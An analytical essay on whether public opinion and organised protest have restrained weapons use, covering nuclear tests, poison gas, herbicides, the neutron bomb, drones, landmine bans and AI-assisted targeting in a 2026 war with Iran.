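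Experiments could help separate the influence of public opinion from that of colleagues' views, but so far they have varied only public opinion. The Israeli legislators all read that the security establishment was divided, and everyone in the nuclear experiment read that the government was divided. Officials have the most freedom to follow the public when their colleagues disagree with one another, so these studies probably measured the effect of public opinion under favourable conditions. Johnson and his closest advisers were not divided over nuclear weapons at Khe Sanh, and a poll seems unlikely to have changed their minds.

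A better test would vary both what officials read about public opinion and what they read about their colleagues' views, for instance by pairing a poll showing public opposition with unanimous support from generals. The two influences cannot be separated in the case of Nixon's abandoned 1969 offensive, because opposition in the cabinet coincided with preparations for mass protest.

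## Has organised protest kept weapons out of use?

Opinion polls count someone who mildly dislikes a weapon the same as someone who will spend years marching against it, writing to legislators and questioning candidates. Politicians hear mostly from the committed opponent, so a well-organised minority could restrain a government even when most voters would accept a weapon or have never thought about it. Nixon's worry about demonstrations in 1969 is one example, though those demonstrators opposed the Vietnam War rather than any particular weapon. Campaigns against weapons usually work more slowly. Their supporters claim that the campaigns have made some weapons so disreputable that officials no longer propose them.

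### How a taboo might form

Tannenwald describes four routes by which the nuclear taboo developed:

- Societal pressure comes from below. Campaigners, churches, scientists and international organisations turn a weapon into a public issue and press governments to change their policies.
- In normative power politics, a government tries to discredit a weapon that gives its rival an advantage.
- Individual leaders hold back because they think using the weapon would be wrong, or doubt that it would achieve anything.
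- Non-use, repeated for whatever reason, becomes a convention and eventually an obligation, much as custom becomes law between states.

She gives much of the credit to grassroots pressure. In the 1940s the bomb did not much trouble Americans, who thought of it mainly as a very large explosive. Then in 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and about 32 million Japanese eventually signed a petition against the weapons. Scientists found radioactive strontium from the tests in animal bones and milk products. Albert Schweitzer, a physician famous for his hospital in Africa, appealed by radio in 1957 for an end to testing. Campaigners thus taught people to think of the bomb as closer to poison gas than to high explosive. By the mid-1950s American polls were beginning to show majorities against using nuclear weapons first.

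The Soviet Union encouraged some of the protest against nuclear weapons because it had more conventional forces than the West and relied less on nuclear weapons, so it had less to lose from a ban. The communist-led World Peace Council organised the Stockholm petition of 1950, which 500 million people signed, and China's leaders hoped it would discourage the Americans from using the bomb in Korea. Tannenwald argues that this propaganda worked partly because Western campaigners and developing countries held similar views.

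The obvious rival explanation is stalemate, since each superpower could eventually destroy the other. Tannenwald replies that the stalemate came only in the 1960s, when a tentative taboo already existed. Eisenhower's government tried in the years after the Korean War to make small nuclear weapons seem ordinary. In October 1953 it adopted a policy of treating them "as available for use as other munitions", and Dulles argued in speeches and articles that they need not cause vast destruction. The effort failed, and Dulles told the National Security Council in May 1957 that world opinion was not ready. In 1958 Eisenhower told him that perhaps two-thirds of the world and half of American opinion opposed their policy of massive retaliation, the threat to answer aggression with nuclear attack. He was discussing a peacetime doctrine, however, rather than a decision to drop a bomb.

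She argues persuasively about the superpowers' stalemate but says little about other strategic reasons for restraint. The mass protests of 1954 also came too late to explain why Truman and Eisenhower did not use the bomb in the Korean War, and Eisenhower and Dulles were already complaining of a taboo in 1953. Protest therefore probably strengthened a restraint that had begun for other reasons. Tannenwald also allows for chance, writing that the taboo might have developed quite differently or not at all if Eisenhower had been president before Truman.

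### The campaign against nuclear tests

In *The Power of Protest* (2004), the historian Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the nuclear disarmament movement, argues that leaving the movement out of the story of nuclear restraint is like leaving the civil rights movement out of the story of civil rights legislation. His best evidence concerns nuclear testing. When the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958, the United States and Britain joined the moratorium. An exasperated Eisenhower said that testing was "not evil" but that people "have been brought to believe that it is!"

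Kennedy worried about protest too. According to the minutes of a National Security Council meeting in November 1961, he doubted the government could ever test in Nevada again "for domestic political reasons". A year later he discussed a test ban with Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and co-chair of SANE, the largest American campaign against testing. PeaceVoice's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World* describes how Cousins travelled between Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, and helped write the speech that opened the way to negotiations. In 1963 the two countries and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, gave most of the credit for the treaty to SANE and Women Strike for Peace, another campaign, but McGeorge Bundy thought world opinion had been the main cause.

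These officials had little reason to credit their critics unless they believed it. But the restraint was limited. The 1958 moratorium collapsed in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed. Kennedy resumed atmospheric tests in 1962, mostly over the Pacific rather than in Nevada, so protest at home may have done more to change where the tests took place than to prevent them. The 1963 treaty still allowed both countries to test underground, where they exploded more weapons after the treaty than they had exploded in total before it. The treaty did end most of the fallout that had brought many people into the movement.

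Both governments also had diplomatic reasons for reaching the same result. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had just frightened them, and neither thought it could make itself safe alone. In a 1999 review of Wittner's *Resisting the Bomb*, Geoffrey Pearson asked whether credit belonged to the movement or to statesmen influenced by anxious publics. The two answers are compatible, because Cousins's errand was useful only to leaders who already wanted an agreement.

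The Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb* records two sympathetic objections to Wittner. David Patterson, a former editor of the State Department's published records, thought most leaders were pragmatic and that the movement was one of several important influences on them. Stan Riveles, a retired arms negotiator, agreed that he and his colleagues had responded to campaigners every day. But he said officials also tried to shape public opinion and had far more freedom than the "beleaguered, apprehensive officials" Wittner describes.

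Riveles's example was the "zero option" of 1981, Ronald Reagan's offer to cancel new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union removed its own intermediate-range missiles. According to Riveles, the administration expected Moscow to refuse and made the offer to win support for the deployment. The missiles arrived in late 1983 despite enormous demonstrations in European capitals. Four years later, however, Mikhail Gorbachev accepted the offer, and George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, recalled that going back on it would have been "political dynamite". The protesters had pushed Reagan into a promise that he later found too politically dangerous to break. The resulting treaty lasted until 2019.

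All of these decisions concerned tests and deployments. History News Network's *What Has Prevented Nuclear War?* extends the argument to wartime use, citing Bundy's later statement that no president who used the bomb in Vietnam could have hoped for his countrymen's support. But Bundy was describing a hypothetical, and the records from Korea and Vietnam contain much more about allies, targets and escalation than about protesters. Kenneth Adelman, who directed Reagan's arms control agency for most of his presidency, said he never heard anybody raise the subject of using nuclear weapons. That might be because the movement succeeded, or because Reagan fought no large war.

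### Poison gas in the Second World War

Poison gas is a case where people had already condemned a weapon before a government came under pressure to use it. After the gas deaths of the First World War, governments agreed in the 1925 Geneva Protocol not to use chemical weapons. The United States signed the protocol, but the best-organised minority there favoured gas. The army's Chemical Warfare Service, veterans' groups and the chemical industry lobbied against the protocol, and the Senate had still not ratified it by the Second World War.

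Roosevelt treated the ban on poison gas as binding. In June 1943 he said that the "general opinion of civilized mankind" had outlawed gas and that the United States would not use it unless its enemies did so first. The historian Barton Bernstein writes in *Why We Didn't Use Poison Gas in World War II* (American Heritage, 1985) that Roosevelt sincerely believed this, and that his opposition discouraged some military planners from raising the matter. Meanwhile, the Chemical Warfare Service grew from about 500 people in the mid-1930s to more than 60,000 in 1942.

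American casualties passed 3,400 in four days of fighting on the Pacific island of Tarawa in November 1943. General William Porter, chief of the army's Chemical Warfare Service, then asked to use gas against Japan. Some newspapers agreed with him, but about three-quarters of Americans did not. The army refused on military grounds. General Thomas Handy argued that using gas on Japan might lead Germany to use it against the coming landings in France. Admiral Ernest King, the chief of naval operations, thought gas was less effective, pound for pound, than high explosive.

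Winston Churchill did not share Roosevelt's scruples. After German flying bombs began hitting London in June 1944, he proposed to "drench the cities of the Ruhr" with gas. He told his military advisers that considering morality was absurd when everyone had used gas in the last war, and compared changing moral views to changing skirt lengths. The advisers answered that gas would divert aircraft from more effective bombing, would not be decisive, and would invite retaliation on Britain. Churchill gave way, complaining that he could not fight "the parsons and the warriors" at once. He had been ready to ignore the moral objections, so the military ones probably stopped him.

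Germany's restraint also had practical causes. Legro (2000) finds that the German army and its chemists had no qualms about gas. The army put less emphasis on gas because it feared Allied retaliation, many of its newest chemical agents were not ready to use in 1939, raw materials were short, and early conventional attacks had succeeded.

By May 1945 Germany had surrendered, removing one strong reason for American restraint. The United States had produced about 135,000 tons of chemical agents and Japan about 7,500. Marshall wanted to use gas on Japanese soldiers fighting to the death in caves, and he raised this with Stimson and McCloy on 29 May, the same day he questioned using the atomic bomb on cities. Bernstein (2015) finds that neither man showed any interest in the gas proposal. McCloy, however, later argued for reconsidering the policy because the public might demand gas as casualties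 rose. General MacArthur saw no reason not to use any kind of gas on Japan at once.

Public resistance to gas was also weakening. The National WWII Museum reports polls that asked whether Americans would approve of gassing the Japanese if it would shorten the war. Disapproval fell from 75 percent in September 1944 to 65 percent in March 1945 and 54 percent in June, after the worst of the fighting on Okinawa. Army planners thought a "program of education" comparing gas with flamethrowers would overcome the remaining objections. They saw public opinion as a problem they could manage, and McCloy expected it to push the government towards using gas.

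The museum says that public opinion was very much taken into account and that plans to use gas were also tactically unsound. The records better support the tactical point. Another article from the museum, *The Horribles*, says that Truman refused Marshall's request and cited Roosevelt's pledge. Bernstein finds that Marshall apparently never asked Truman. An army briefing paper for the Potsdam Conference in July said that the Joint Chiefs had discussed the matter informally, which would be odd if Truman had already refused.

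Among the most senior military advisers, only Admiral Leahy objected to gas on moral grounds. Even Marshall called it useful rather than necessary, and the army air forces preferred to keep burning cities. Bernstein thinks Truman might have yielded if the war had lasted into the winter, because the public might have demanded gas and Truman was less committed than Roosevelt to avoiding it. Half of Americans still rejected gas in August 1945, even to reduce American casualties, but by then the atomic bomb had made the question moot. The restraint held until the end of the war, but there was no long invasion to test it.

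### Tear gas, herbicides and germs

In Vietnam, American forces used chemicals that the government did not count as chemical weapons. They sprayed about 19 million gallons of herbicide between 1962 and 1971 to strip forests and destroy crops, and fired tear gas into tunnels and bunkers. Press reports about the tear gas caused an outcry in March 1965. Commanders stopped using it for several months, then went back to using it, in far larger amounts.

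Scientists led the opposition to the use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam. In 1967 more than 5,000 of them, including 17 Nobel laureates, signed a petition asking President Johnson to stop using both. In March 1968 nerve gas from an army test killed several thousand sheep in Utah, and accidents like this alarmed people who had shown little interest in the defoliation of Vietnam. Representative Richard McCarthy of New York cited the sheep deaths when he asked why the government was testing weapons so carelessly. A newspaper editorial supporting him, quoted in CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological warfare, argued that spraying crops and gassing troops violated at least the spirit of the Geneva Protocol.

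In 1969 Nixon ordered a review of chemical and biological weapons policy at the request of Laird, his secretary of defense. Officials treated tear gas and herbicides separately from the start, and the State Department's *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* put them in a different category from other chemical weapons. Minutes published by the Nixon Library (2019) show that Kissinger's review group asked for the arguments for and against a reservation to the Geneva Protocol for tear gas, and asked whether only a president should be able to approve its use outside Vietnam. Tear gas and herbicides, which US forces were already using in Vietnam, were thus the hardest weapons to give up.

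On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons and promised not to use lethal or incapacitating chemical weapons first. Kissinger's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* records that Nixon also decided to send the Geneva Protocol to the Senate. Public criticism helps to explain why he acted then. But his speechwriter William Safire remembered him saying in private that the country would never use germs, and that if somebody used them on Americans, "we'll nuke 'em". Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* finds it more plausible that defence planners feared poorer countries would acquire cheap biological weapons to counter the American nuclear arsenal than that the dead sheep moved Nixon. The United States had thousands of nuclear weapons, so it lost little by giving up biological ones, and it gained a norm that might keep other countries from having them.

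The campaign against herbicides took longer. In April 1970 the Pentagon suspended Agent Orange, the most widely used mixture, after studies linked one of its ingredients to birth defects in laboratory animals. In December the White House announced that it would phase out the remaining spraying, as a commission of American scientists reported severe damage to mangrove forests and crops. By then most American troops were leaving. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee also refused to approve the Geneva Protocol under Nixon's interpretation, which excluded herbicides and tear gas.

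Gerald Ford broke the deadlock by agreeing to renounce, as a matter of national policy and with exceptions, the first use of herbicides and tear gas in war. The Senate approved the Geneva Protocol in December 1974. Ford's Executive Order 11850 of 8 April 1975 still allows herbicides around the defences of American bases, and tear gas for defensive purposes that save lives, such as rescuing pilots. Scientists and senators got the order about eight years after the 1967 petition. Saigon fell three weeks after Ford signed it, so it had no practical effect on his commanders in the war that had caused the dispute.

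### The neutron bomb

The neutron bomb was a small nuclear weapon that released more radiation and less blast and heat than others of its size. American planners wanted it to kill Soviet tank crews in Germany with less damage to nearby towns. In June 1977 *The Washington Post* revealed that the budget included money for it, and European campaigners soon described it as a weapon that killed people and spared property. A Dutch campaign collected more than a million signatures. The Soviet Union also campaigned against it.

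On 7 April 1978 President Jimmy Carter deferred production of the neutron bomb, against the advice of his most senior foreign-policy and defence officials. Zbigniew Brzezinski, his national security adviser, wrote in his memoirs that Carter did not want his administration to be remembered for introducing bombs that kill people and leave buildings intact. Carter also complained that no European government would publicly ask for the weapon. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, had risked a quarrel in his own party by agreeing to accept it if other allies did too, and the reversal infuriated him. Carter therefore acted partly from conscience and partly because European governments feared their voters.

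Tannenwald thinks the neutron bomb episode cannot be explained without a strengthening taboo. The weapon was hardly more inhumane than the warheads NATO already kept in Europe, and the political theorist Stanley Hoffmann observed that in principle it met the requirements of just war theory. Opponents feared it would make nuclear war seem possible to fight. Many Europeans also objected because the war would be fought on their land.

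In August 1981 Reagan ordered the production of neutron warheads. The United States built them, but kept them on its own territory and later retired them. Protest had thus kept the warheads out of Europe but had not prevented their production. NATO lost little, because it already had thousands of other battlefield nuclear weapons in Europe.

### Armed drones

Protest has done little to restrain the use of armed drones. After 2001 American presidents used them to kill suspected terrorists in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, countries where the United States was not officially at war. Lawyers, human rights groups and peace campaigners objected that the strikes were secret, legally doubtful and often killed bystanders. But in a Washington Post–ABC News poll of February 2012, 83 percent of Americans approved of using drones against terrorist suspects overseas. The Pew Research Center, which asked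 Americans specifically about strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, found 58 percent in favour and 35 percent against in 2015. In 2014 Pew had surveyed 44 countries and found that majorities or pluralities in 39 of them opposed the strikes.

In a May 2013 speech, Barack Obama said that the secrecy and precision of drone strikes could shield the government from the scrutiny that a troop deployment invites, and could lead a president to see drones as "a cure-all for terrorism". This fits the idea of public enabling, since approval at home and the absence of American casualties made the strikes easier to order. Obama announced stricter rules, including one requiring near-certainty that no civilians would die. Donald Trump relaxed the rules in 2017, and voters did not punish him in any obvious way.

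Campaigners against drones had little basis for establishing a taboo. A missile fired from a drone does the same damage as one fired from a manned aircraft, so no clear line separates drone strikes from other air strikes. The people killed were far away and the government seldom acknowledged them, whereas fallout from nuclear tests had reached American milk. The campaigners also had few senior allies in the armed forces and the CIA, where officials considered drones among their most useful weapons.

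### Why some campaigns lasted

Even a small use of gas, germs or nuclear weapons unmistakably crosses a line that everybody recognises. The exemptions for tear gas blurred that line, and commanders made full use of them. But a clear line was never enough on its own to rule out a weapon, and in 1945 Marshall was ready to use gas because he thought it would save lives. Visible harm, such as nuclear fallout and the deaths of several thousand sheep in Utah, helped campaigners to recruit people, although the sheep deaths influenced American politics more than the damage to Vietnam's forests did.

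Campaigns also needed somebody inside the government who agreed with them or found them useful. Kennedy listened to Wiesner and Cousins, Laird wanted the review of chemical and biological weapons, and senators delayed ratification of the Protocol. The drone campaigners had nobody comparable. The most consistent feature of the successful campaigns, however, is that the armed forces lost little by complying. They could test underground, could rely on nuclear weapons instead of biological ones, and no longer needed herbicides by 1975.

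There are few cases, and the features often occurred together, so it is hard to tell, for example, whether officials became allies because protest persuaded them or because the weapon was already of little use. Landmines and cluster munitions are a better test because a strong campaign won bans on them when they seemed dispensable, and European governments have since come to want them again.

### Landmines and cluster munitions

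An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or touches it, and can do so decades after a war. In 1992 six humanitarian organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. The campaign made a simple demand for a complete ban and could point to visible victims, many of them children and farmers who had lost legs in Cambodia, Angola and Afghanistan. Its allies included fifteen retired American commanders, among them Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the 1991 war against Iraq. They wrote to President Bill Clinton in 1996 in favour of a ban. That October another ally, Canada's foreign minister Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to sign a treaty within little more than a year.

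In Ottawa in December 1997, 122 governments signed the Mine Ban Treaty, which forbids using, making, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines and its coordinator, Jody Williams, shared that year's Nobel Peace Prize. Most of the governments that signed faced no threat of invasion in the 1990s. Clinton refused to sign, mainly because his commanders relied on mines to defend South Korea. American forces have still hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991, so the campaign may have influenced a government that never accepted its treaty. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have since tried to copy its method.

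Cluster munitions scatter many bomblets over a wide area, and those that fail to explode act much like landmines. The UN estimated that Israel left up to a million unexploded bomblets in southern Lebanon in 2006. Norway then led negotiations for a ban. More than 100 countries have joined the resulting 2008 convention, but the United States, Russia and Ukraine have not.

On 7 July 2023 President Joe Biden announced that he would send cluster shells to Ukraine, which was running short of ordinary ammunition. He called it a very difficult decision. His press secretary had said in 2022 that Russian use of such weapons would potentially be a war crime. Britain, Canada and Spain, which had all joined the convention banning cluster munitions, said that they opposed using them but did not withhold their own aid to Ukraine. On 13 July the House of Representatives voted 276 to 147 against an amendment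 to forbid the transfer. The amendment's supporters included Republicans who opposed any aid to Ukraine and Democrats worried about civilians, so the vote is a poor measure of feeling about the weapon. In November 2024 Biden approved anti-personnel mines for Ukraine too.

European governments then began to leave the treaties. Lithuania's parliament had voted in July 2024 to leave the cluster munitions convention, and its withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. Twelve days later the defence ministers of Poland, Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and Finland announced on 1 April that it would prepare to do so. The parliamentary votes were not close:

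| Country | Vote in parliament, 2025 | For | Against | Left the Mine Ban Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 8 May | 107 | 0 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 19 June | 157 | 18 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 25 June | 413 | 15 | 20 February 2026 |

Latvia and Estonia also left the Mine Ban Treaty on 27 December 2025. Ukraine announced in June 2025 that it would withdraw, although the treaty does not let a country at war leave until the fighting ends.

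All of these governments answer to voters, and legislators are unlikely to have voted by such margins if they expected many voters to punish them. The war had also changed what voters wanted from their armed forces. In polls for Yle, the Finnish public broadcaster, support for joining NATO rose from 53 percent in February 2022 to 76 percent that May. The polls were not about mines, but they suggest how quickly the invasion of Ukraine had changed Finns' view of the danger from Russia. Finnish officers had never been enthusiastic about the mine ban, which Finland joined only in 2012, and the country destroyed about a million mines to comply.

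The threshold was as clear in 2025 as in 1997, and the harm was at least as visible, because reporters were filming it in Ukraine every day. But the expected military loss from giving up mines had grown. Russian minefields had helped to stop Ukraine's offensive in the summer of 2023, and governments on Russia's border concluded that they might need mines themselves.

Norway also borders Russia, but it has stayed in the treaty. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, argued that weakening the ban would make it easier for armies elsewhere to use mines again. Norway had hosted the final negotiations in 1997 and put much diplomatic effort into the ban. Its border with Russia is also much shorter, about 200 kilometres in the far north compared with Finland's 1,340.

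## Did voters affect the use of AI in the 2026 war with Iran?

Campaigners could point to visible victims of landmines and fallout, but the damage from a bomb doesn't show whether software helped choose its target. American planners used such software on a large scale when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran hit American bases in return and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes.

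Voters had an unusually good chance to influence this war, because most of them disliked it from the beginning and they elected a new Congress eight months after it started. If public opinion can limit how a government uses AI in war, there should be some sign of it in this one.

### A war without a rally

Presidents often gain support when a war begins. George W. Bush's approval rose 39 points, to 90 percent, after the attacks of September 2001. *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (Ramsay and Gallagher 2026) reviewed the published polls from the first two months of the Iran war and found no such rise. In the first days Fox News found the country evenly split over the military action, while CNN found 41 percent in favour. After the first week nearly every poll put support in the 30s, and by 20 April YouGov found 31 percent support. Some of the variation came from wording, since support was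 lowest when pollsters used the word "war".

By July the public judged the war more harshly. AP-NORC's *Most say the war with Iran is not worth fighting* (2026) reports a survey of 1,165 adults taken between 23 and 27 July, in which 64 percent said the war had not been worth fighting and 33 percent said it had. Ten percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans thought it worthwhile. People were much more divided over what to do next. Twenty-three percent wanted to continue the attacks, 23 percent wanted to stop them, about 30 percent wanted a pause while the government sought a ceasefire, and the rest said they did not know enough.

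Small Wars Journal's *American Public Sours to Iran War [Much] Faster Than Vietnam* (2026) reports that net approval of the decision to attack (approval minus disapproval) was −30 in an Economist/YouGov poll of 10–13 July, a level that took six years to reach in the Vietnam War. The comparison is rough because pollsters in the 1960s asked a different question. Also, about four in five Democrats opposed the Iran war from the start, so some of the opposition was probably to Donald Trump rather than to the war.

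Most people also wanted Congress to have a say. In CNN's poll at the start of the war, 62 percent thought Trump should need congressional approval for any further military action. When a longer question described a resolution that would also bring troops home, only 51 percent were in favour. But only 32 percent of Republicans thought a president needed authorisation from Congress before military action, according to the late April survey of 1,000 adults behind the Institute for Global Affairs' *War President* (2026).

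### Steady opinion and changing policy

Trump changed course several times between February and August. The table lists his decisions alongside polls taken at about the same time. The August figure comes from iDNES.cz's *Američané nevěří vojenskému vedení v Íránu*, a Czech report on a survey of 4,505 Americans.

| 2026 | What Trump did | What the polls showed |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Attacked Iran without a vote in Congress | 41% to 50% in favour |
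| 7 April | Agreed to a two-week ceasefire | 66% approved |
| 13 April | Blockaded Iranian ports | 36% in favour, 44% against |
| June | Reached a preliminary deal | About 30% approved of his handling of Iran |
| July | Resumed air strikes after the deal collapsed | 64% said the war was not worth fighting |
| August | Backed away from a threat of "massive" strikes | 35% approved of the war |

Support for the war hardly changed after April, so steady disapproval alone cannot explain why Trump stopped bombing that month, then imposed a blockade, negotiated and bombed again in July. Iran's actions explain these changes better. Trump made the April ceasefire conditional on the reopening of the strait, and the June deal collapsed when Iran resumed its attacks on merchant ships and the United States reimposed the blockade, according to *Negociatorul-șef al Iranului*, a report by the Romanian news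 agency Mediafax.

The ceasefire was popular, but two-thirds of Americans had wanted to end the war quickly since mid-March, even if that meant not achieving all its goals. Trump kept fighting for three more weeks. If voters pushed him to end the war sooner, it was probably because of petrol prices. AP-NORC found that the share of Americans who called petrol prices a major source of stress rose from 27 percent in February, before the war, to 40 percent in July. But even a president with no election ahead would worry about an oil shortage.

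It is more plausible that public opinion kept Trump from ordering an invasion. In March, AP-NORC's *Most say the United States' recent military actions against Iran* (2026) found 62 percent opposed to sending ground troops. Only 12 percent were in favour, according to Ramsay and Gallagher. Opinion on air strikes against military targets was much more evenly divided, with 33 percent in favour, 39 percent opposed and about a quarter neither. As in the later years of Vietnam, the public objected most to putting American soldiers at risk. But the generals knew without any poll that Iran, a mountainous country of about 90 million people, would be hard to occupy. The minutes that could settle whether public opinion mattered, as such records do for Korea, will probably stay secret for decades.

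In the first week of the war, the Senate voted 53 to 47, and the House 219 to 212, against resolutions that would have required Trump to seek Congress's approval. Republican members who voted with him had the support of most of their voters, since 73 percent of Republicans still approved of his handling of the war in late April. The Democrats offered no plan for ending the war. Ramsay and Gallagher found that the party backed popular measures such as a vote in Congress but did not say how it would deal with Iran. In late April only about a third of Americans trusted either party more on the issue. The Democrats were a weak form of the opposition that Baum and Potter think voters need.

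### The midterm elections

On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Trump conceded that the war was partly to blame for the Republicans' defeat, according to Al-Monitor's *Trump under pressure on Iran war after Republicans' midterms defeat* (2026). His vice president, JD Vance, wrote that "the reason we lost is the war". His evidence, quoted in The Indian Express' *Why Iran believes Trump's midterm defeat gives it the upper hand* (2026), was that Republicans had turned out but many 2024 Trump voters had switched sides.

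The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and tariffs and the immigration crackdown were also unpopular, so it is uncertain how much the war contributed to the defeat. Naharnet's *Iranian officials say midterm results show US voters have rejected Trump's war* (2026) puts most weight on the price of fuel and other goods. Trump gave a similar explanation, telling Fox News that people agreed with what he was doing in Iran but had not been willing to accept higher petrol prices in the short term.

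The Republicans' midterm defeat came too late to constrain the eight months of war before it, but Trump may have anticipated it. CBS News' *Trump admits Iran war played role in GOP's midterm defeat* reports that he had threatened to resume major strikes after the elections. Waiting until people had voted would fit a fear of voters, but he might equally have chosen the date as a deadline for Iran's negotiators, who were talking to Washington through Qatar and other intermediaries. He told *The Wall Street Journal* that he did not regret the war and "would have done it again". He cannot run for president again, so the defeat hurt him less than it hurt his party.

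The vote had a quicker effect in Tehran. Iran's chief negotiator said that Americans had rejected the war, and hardliners argued that Iran should now ask for more in any deal. Iranian officials seem to have judged Trump's threats partly by whether Americans supported them, as Smetana and colleagues' experiment would predict. Voters may therefore have weakened his bargaining position without changing what he wanted to do.

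### What the software did

The Pentagon's main targeting tool was the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. Maven combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to help officers find and rank targets. It is a decision-support system, so a person has to approve what it proposes. In September, Mother Jones cited a *Military Times* report that Maven used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to rank targets by strategic importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who writes about military AI, similarly says that AI tools combined intelligence, helped prioritize targets and built strike packages, the groups of aircraft and weapons that carry out an attack.

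Officials spoke openly about much of the military's use of AI. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces in the region, said in a March video that AI tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days, but that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Pete Hegseth, who heads what the administration now calls the Department of War, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in May, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." In January he had ordered the armed forces to build AI into every part of the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to hitting it.

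Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told a congressional hearing on 16 September that the Pentagon had reported hitting more than 3,000 targets in the first week of the war. The number had reached 13,000 by the ceasefire, 38 days into the war. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, wrote in June that Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had "enabled" American forces to use more than 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets within 96 hours. He was supporting the administration's case for Musk's data centres, so he had a reason to give Grok as much credit as he could.

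Stanley's figures imply about 21 targets an hour. If an officer needed half an hour to check each one, eleven officers on duty at all times could have kept up, and planners had probably checked many of the targets before the war. The speed alone therefore does not prove that human approval was a formality. The number of the software's proposals that officers rejected would be more revealing, but the Pentagon has not published it. An officer who receives a ranked list with the legal argument already written has to find a reason to say no, and he may do so less often than one who has to make the case himself. Hegseth's assurance could be accurate even if officers hardly ever rejected a target.

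### What voters knew

In September the Institute for Global Affairs and YouGov asked Americans how much they had heard about the military's use of AI in the war. According to Mother Jones, only 8 percent had heard "a lot", almost two-thirds "only a little" and four in ten "nothing at all". The last two figures cannot both be right, because the three shares add up to well over 100 percent. The 8 percent is at least believable, given that 41 percent told Ipsos (2026) in July that they had heard "a lot" about the fighting with Iran resuming.

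Secrecy does not explain this gap, because officials publicized their use of AI, whereas Nixon hid the bombing of Cambodia. Hegseth promoted an "AI-first" department, and Stanley credited a chatbot with helping to hit 2,000 targets. They seem not to have expected voters to object. But in a Politico survey that month, more than 60 percent of Americans thought it at least moderately likely that AI would kill everyone. Jonathan Guyer, who helped write the September survey, thought people would be shocked to learn that the tool they used for homework was also used by intelligence officers.

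Even well-informed voters might have found little to object to in the official account. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, commissioned a poll of 1,976 adults on 25 February. In it, 79 percent wanted a human to make the final decision on lethal force (ITIF 2026). Cooper and Hegseth said that this was already the rule. Voters had no way to check this claim, and those who believed it had no reason to punish anyone.

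### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, an American attack hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Institute for Global Affairs' *How Americans View the Iran War* (2026) reports that a single Tomahawk cruise missile killed 156 people, most of them children of primary-school age. Mother Jones reports more than 150 deaths and refers to several missiles. Iranian officials gave higher figures, at least 175 in some reports. Seven months later, UN experts called the strike a crime against humanity.

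Reporters asked almost immediately whether Claude had picked the school. In March, officials told *The New York Times* that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible and traced the mistake to outdated intelligence that still placed the building within a neighbouring Revolutionary Guards naval base. The officials thought human error was a more likely cause than new technology.

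That account leaves open whether the software played a part. If Maven drew on the same outdated entry, it could have ranked the school as a military target and passed it on faster than a person would have. It is also possible that planners had listed the site years earlier and that no model was involved. The campaign did use AI tools, and the people who approved this target did not notice that it was a school. No public evidence shows that Claude or Maven proposed it.

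Mother Jones also reports that Claude's target selection is about 60 percent accurate in good conditions and 30 percent in bad weather. Those figures closely match ones that Bloomberg published in 2024 for how accurately an older version of Maven recognised vehicles in images, so they are probably weak evidence about Claude or Minab.

The school strike was the event of the war most likely to turn voters against AI targeting, because it killed children and the suspicion that AI had helped to choose the target was widely reported. More than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth in March to ask whether Maven had helped to identify the school. The strike's effect on public opinion is hard to measure because it came on the first day, so there is no earlier wartime poll for comparison. Americans did care about civilians in general. In the April survey, 55 percent said that it would be morally unacceptable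 to strike power, fuel or water systems used mostly by civilians, though 51 percent of Republicans found it acceptable. The Pentagon kept using AI tools, and Stanley's claim about Grok came three months after the school became news.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The sharpest dispute over limits on military AI began before the war and was not about Iran. Anthropic had supplied its AI model, Claude, to the Pentagon on condition that it not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose and gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. On 26 February Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused, arguing that current AI models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. He did not object to the work Claude was already doing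 for the armed forces, which he said included intelligence analysis and operational planning.

A Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in either of the forbidden uses but would not let a company dictate the terms of its decisions. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation normally meant for firms linked to foreign adversaries. The bombing of Iran began the next day, and Claude was reportedly still in use inside Maven.

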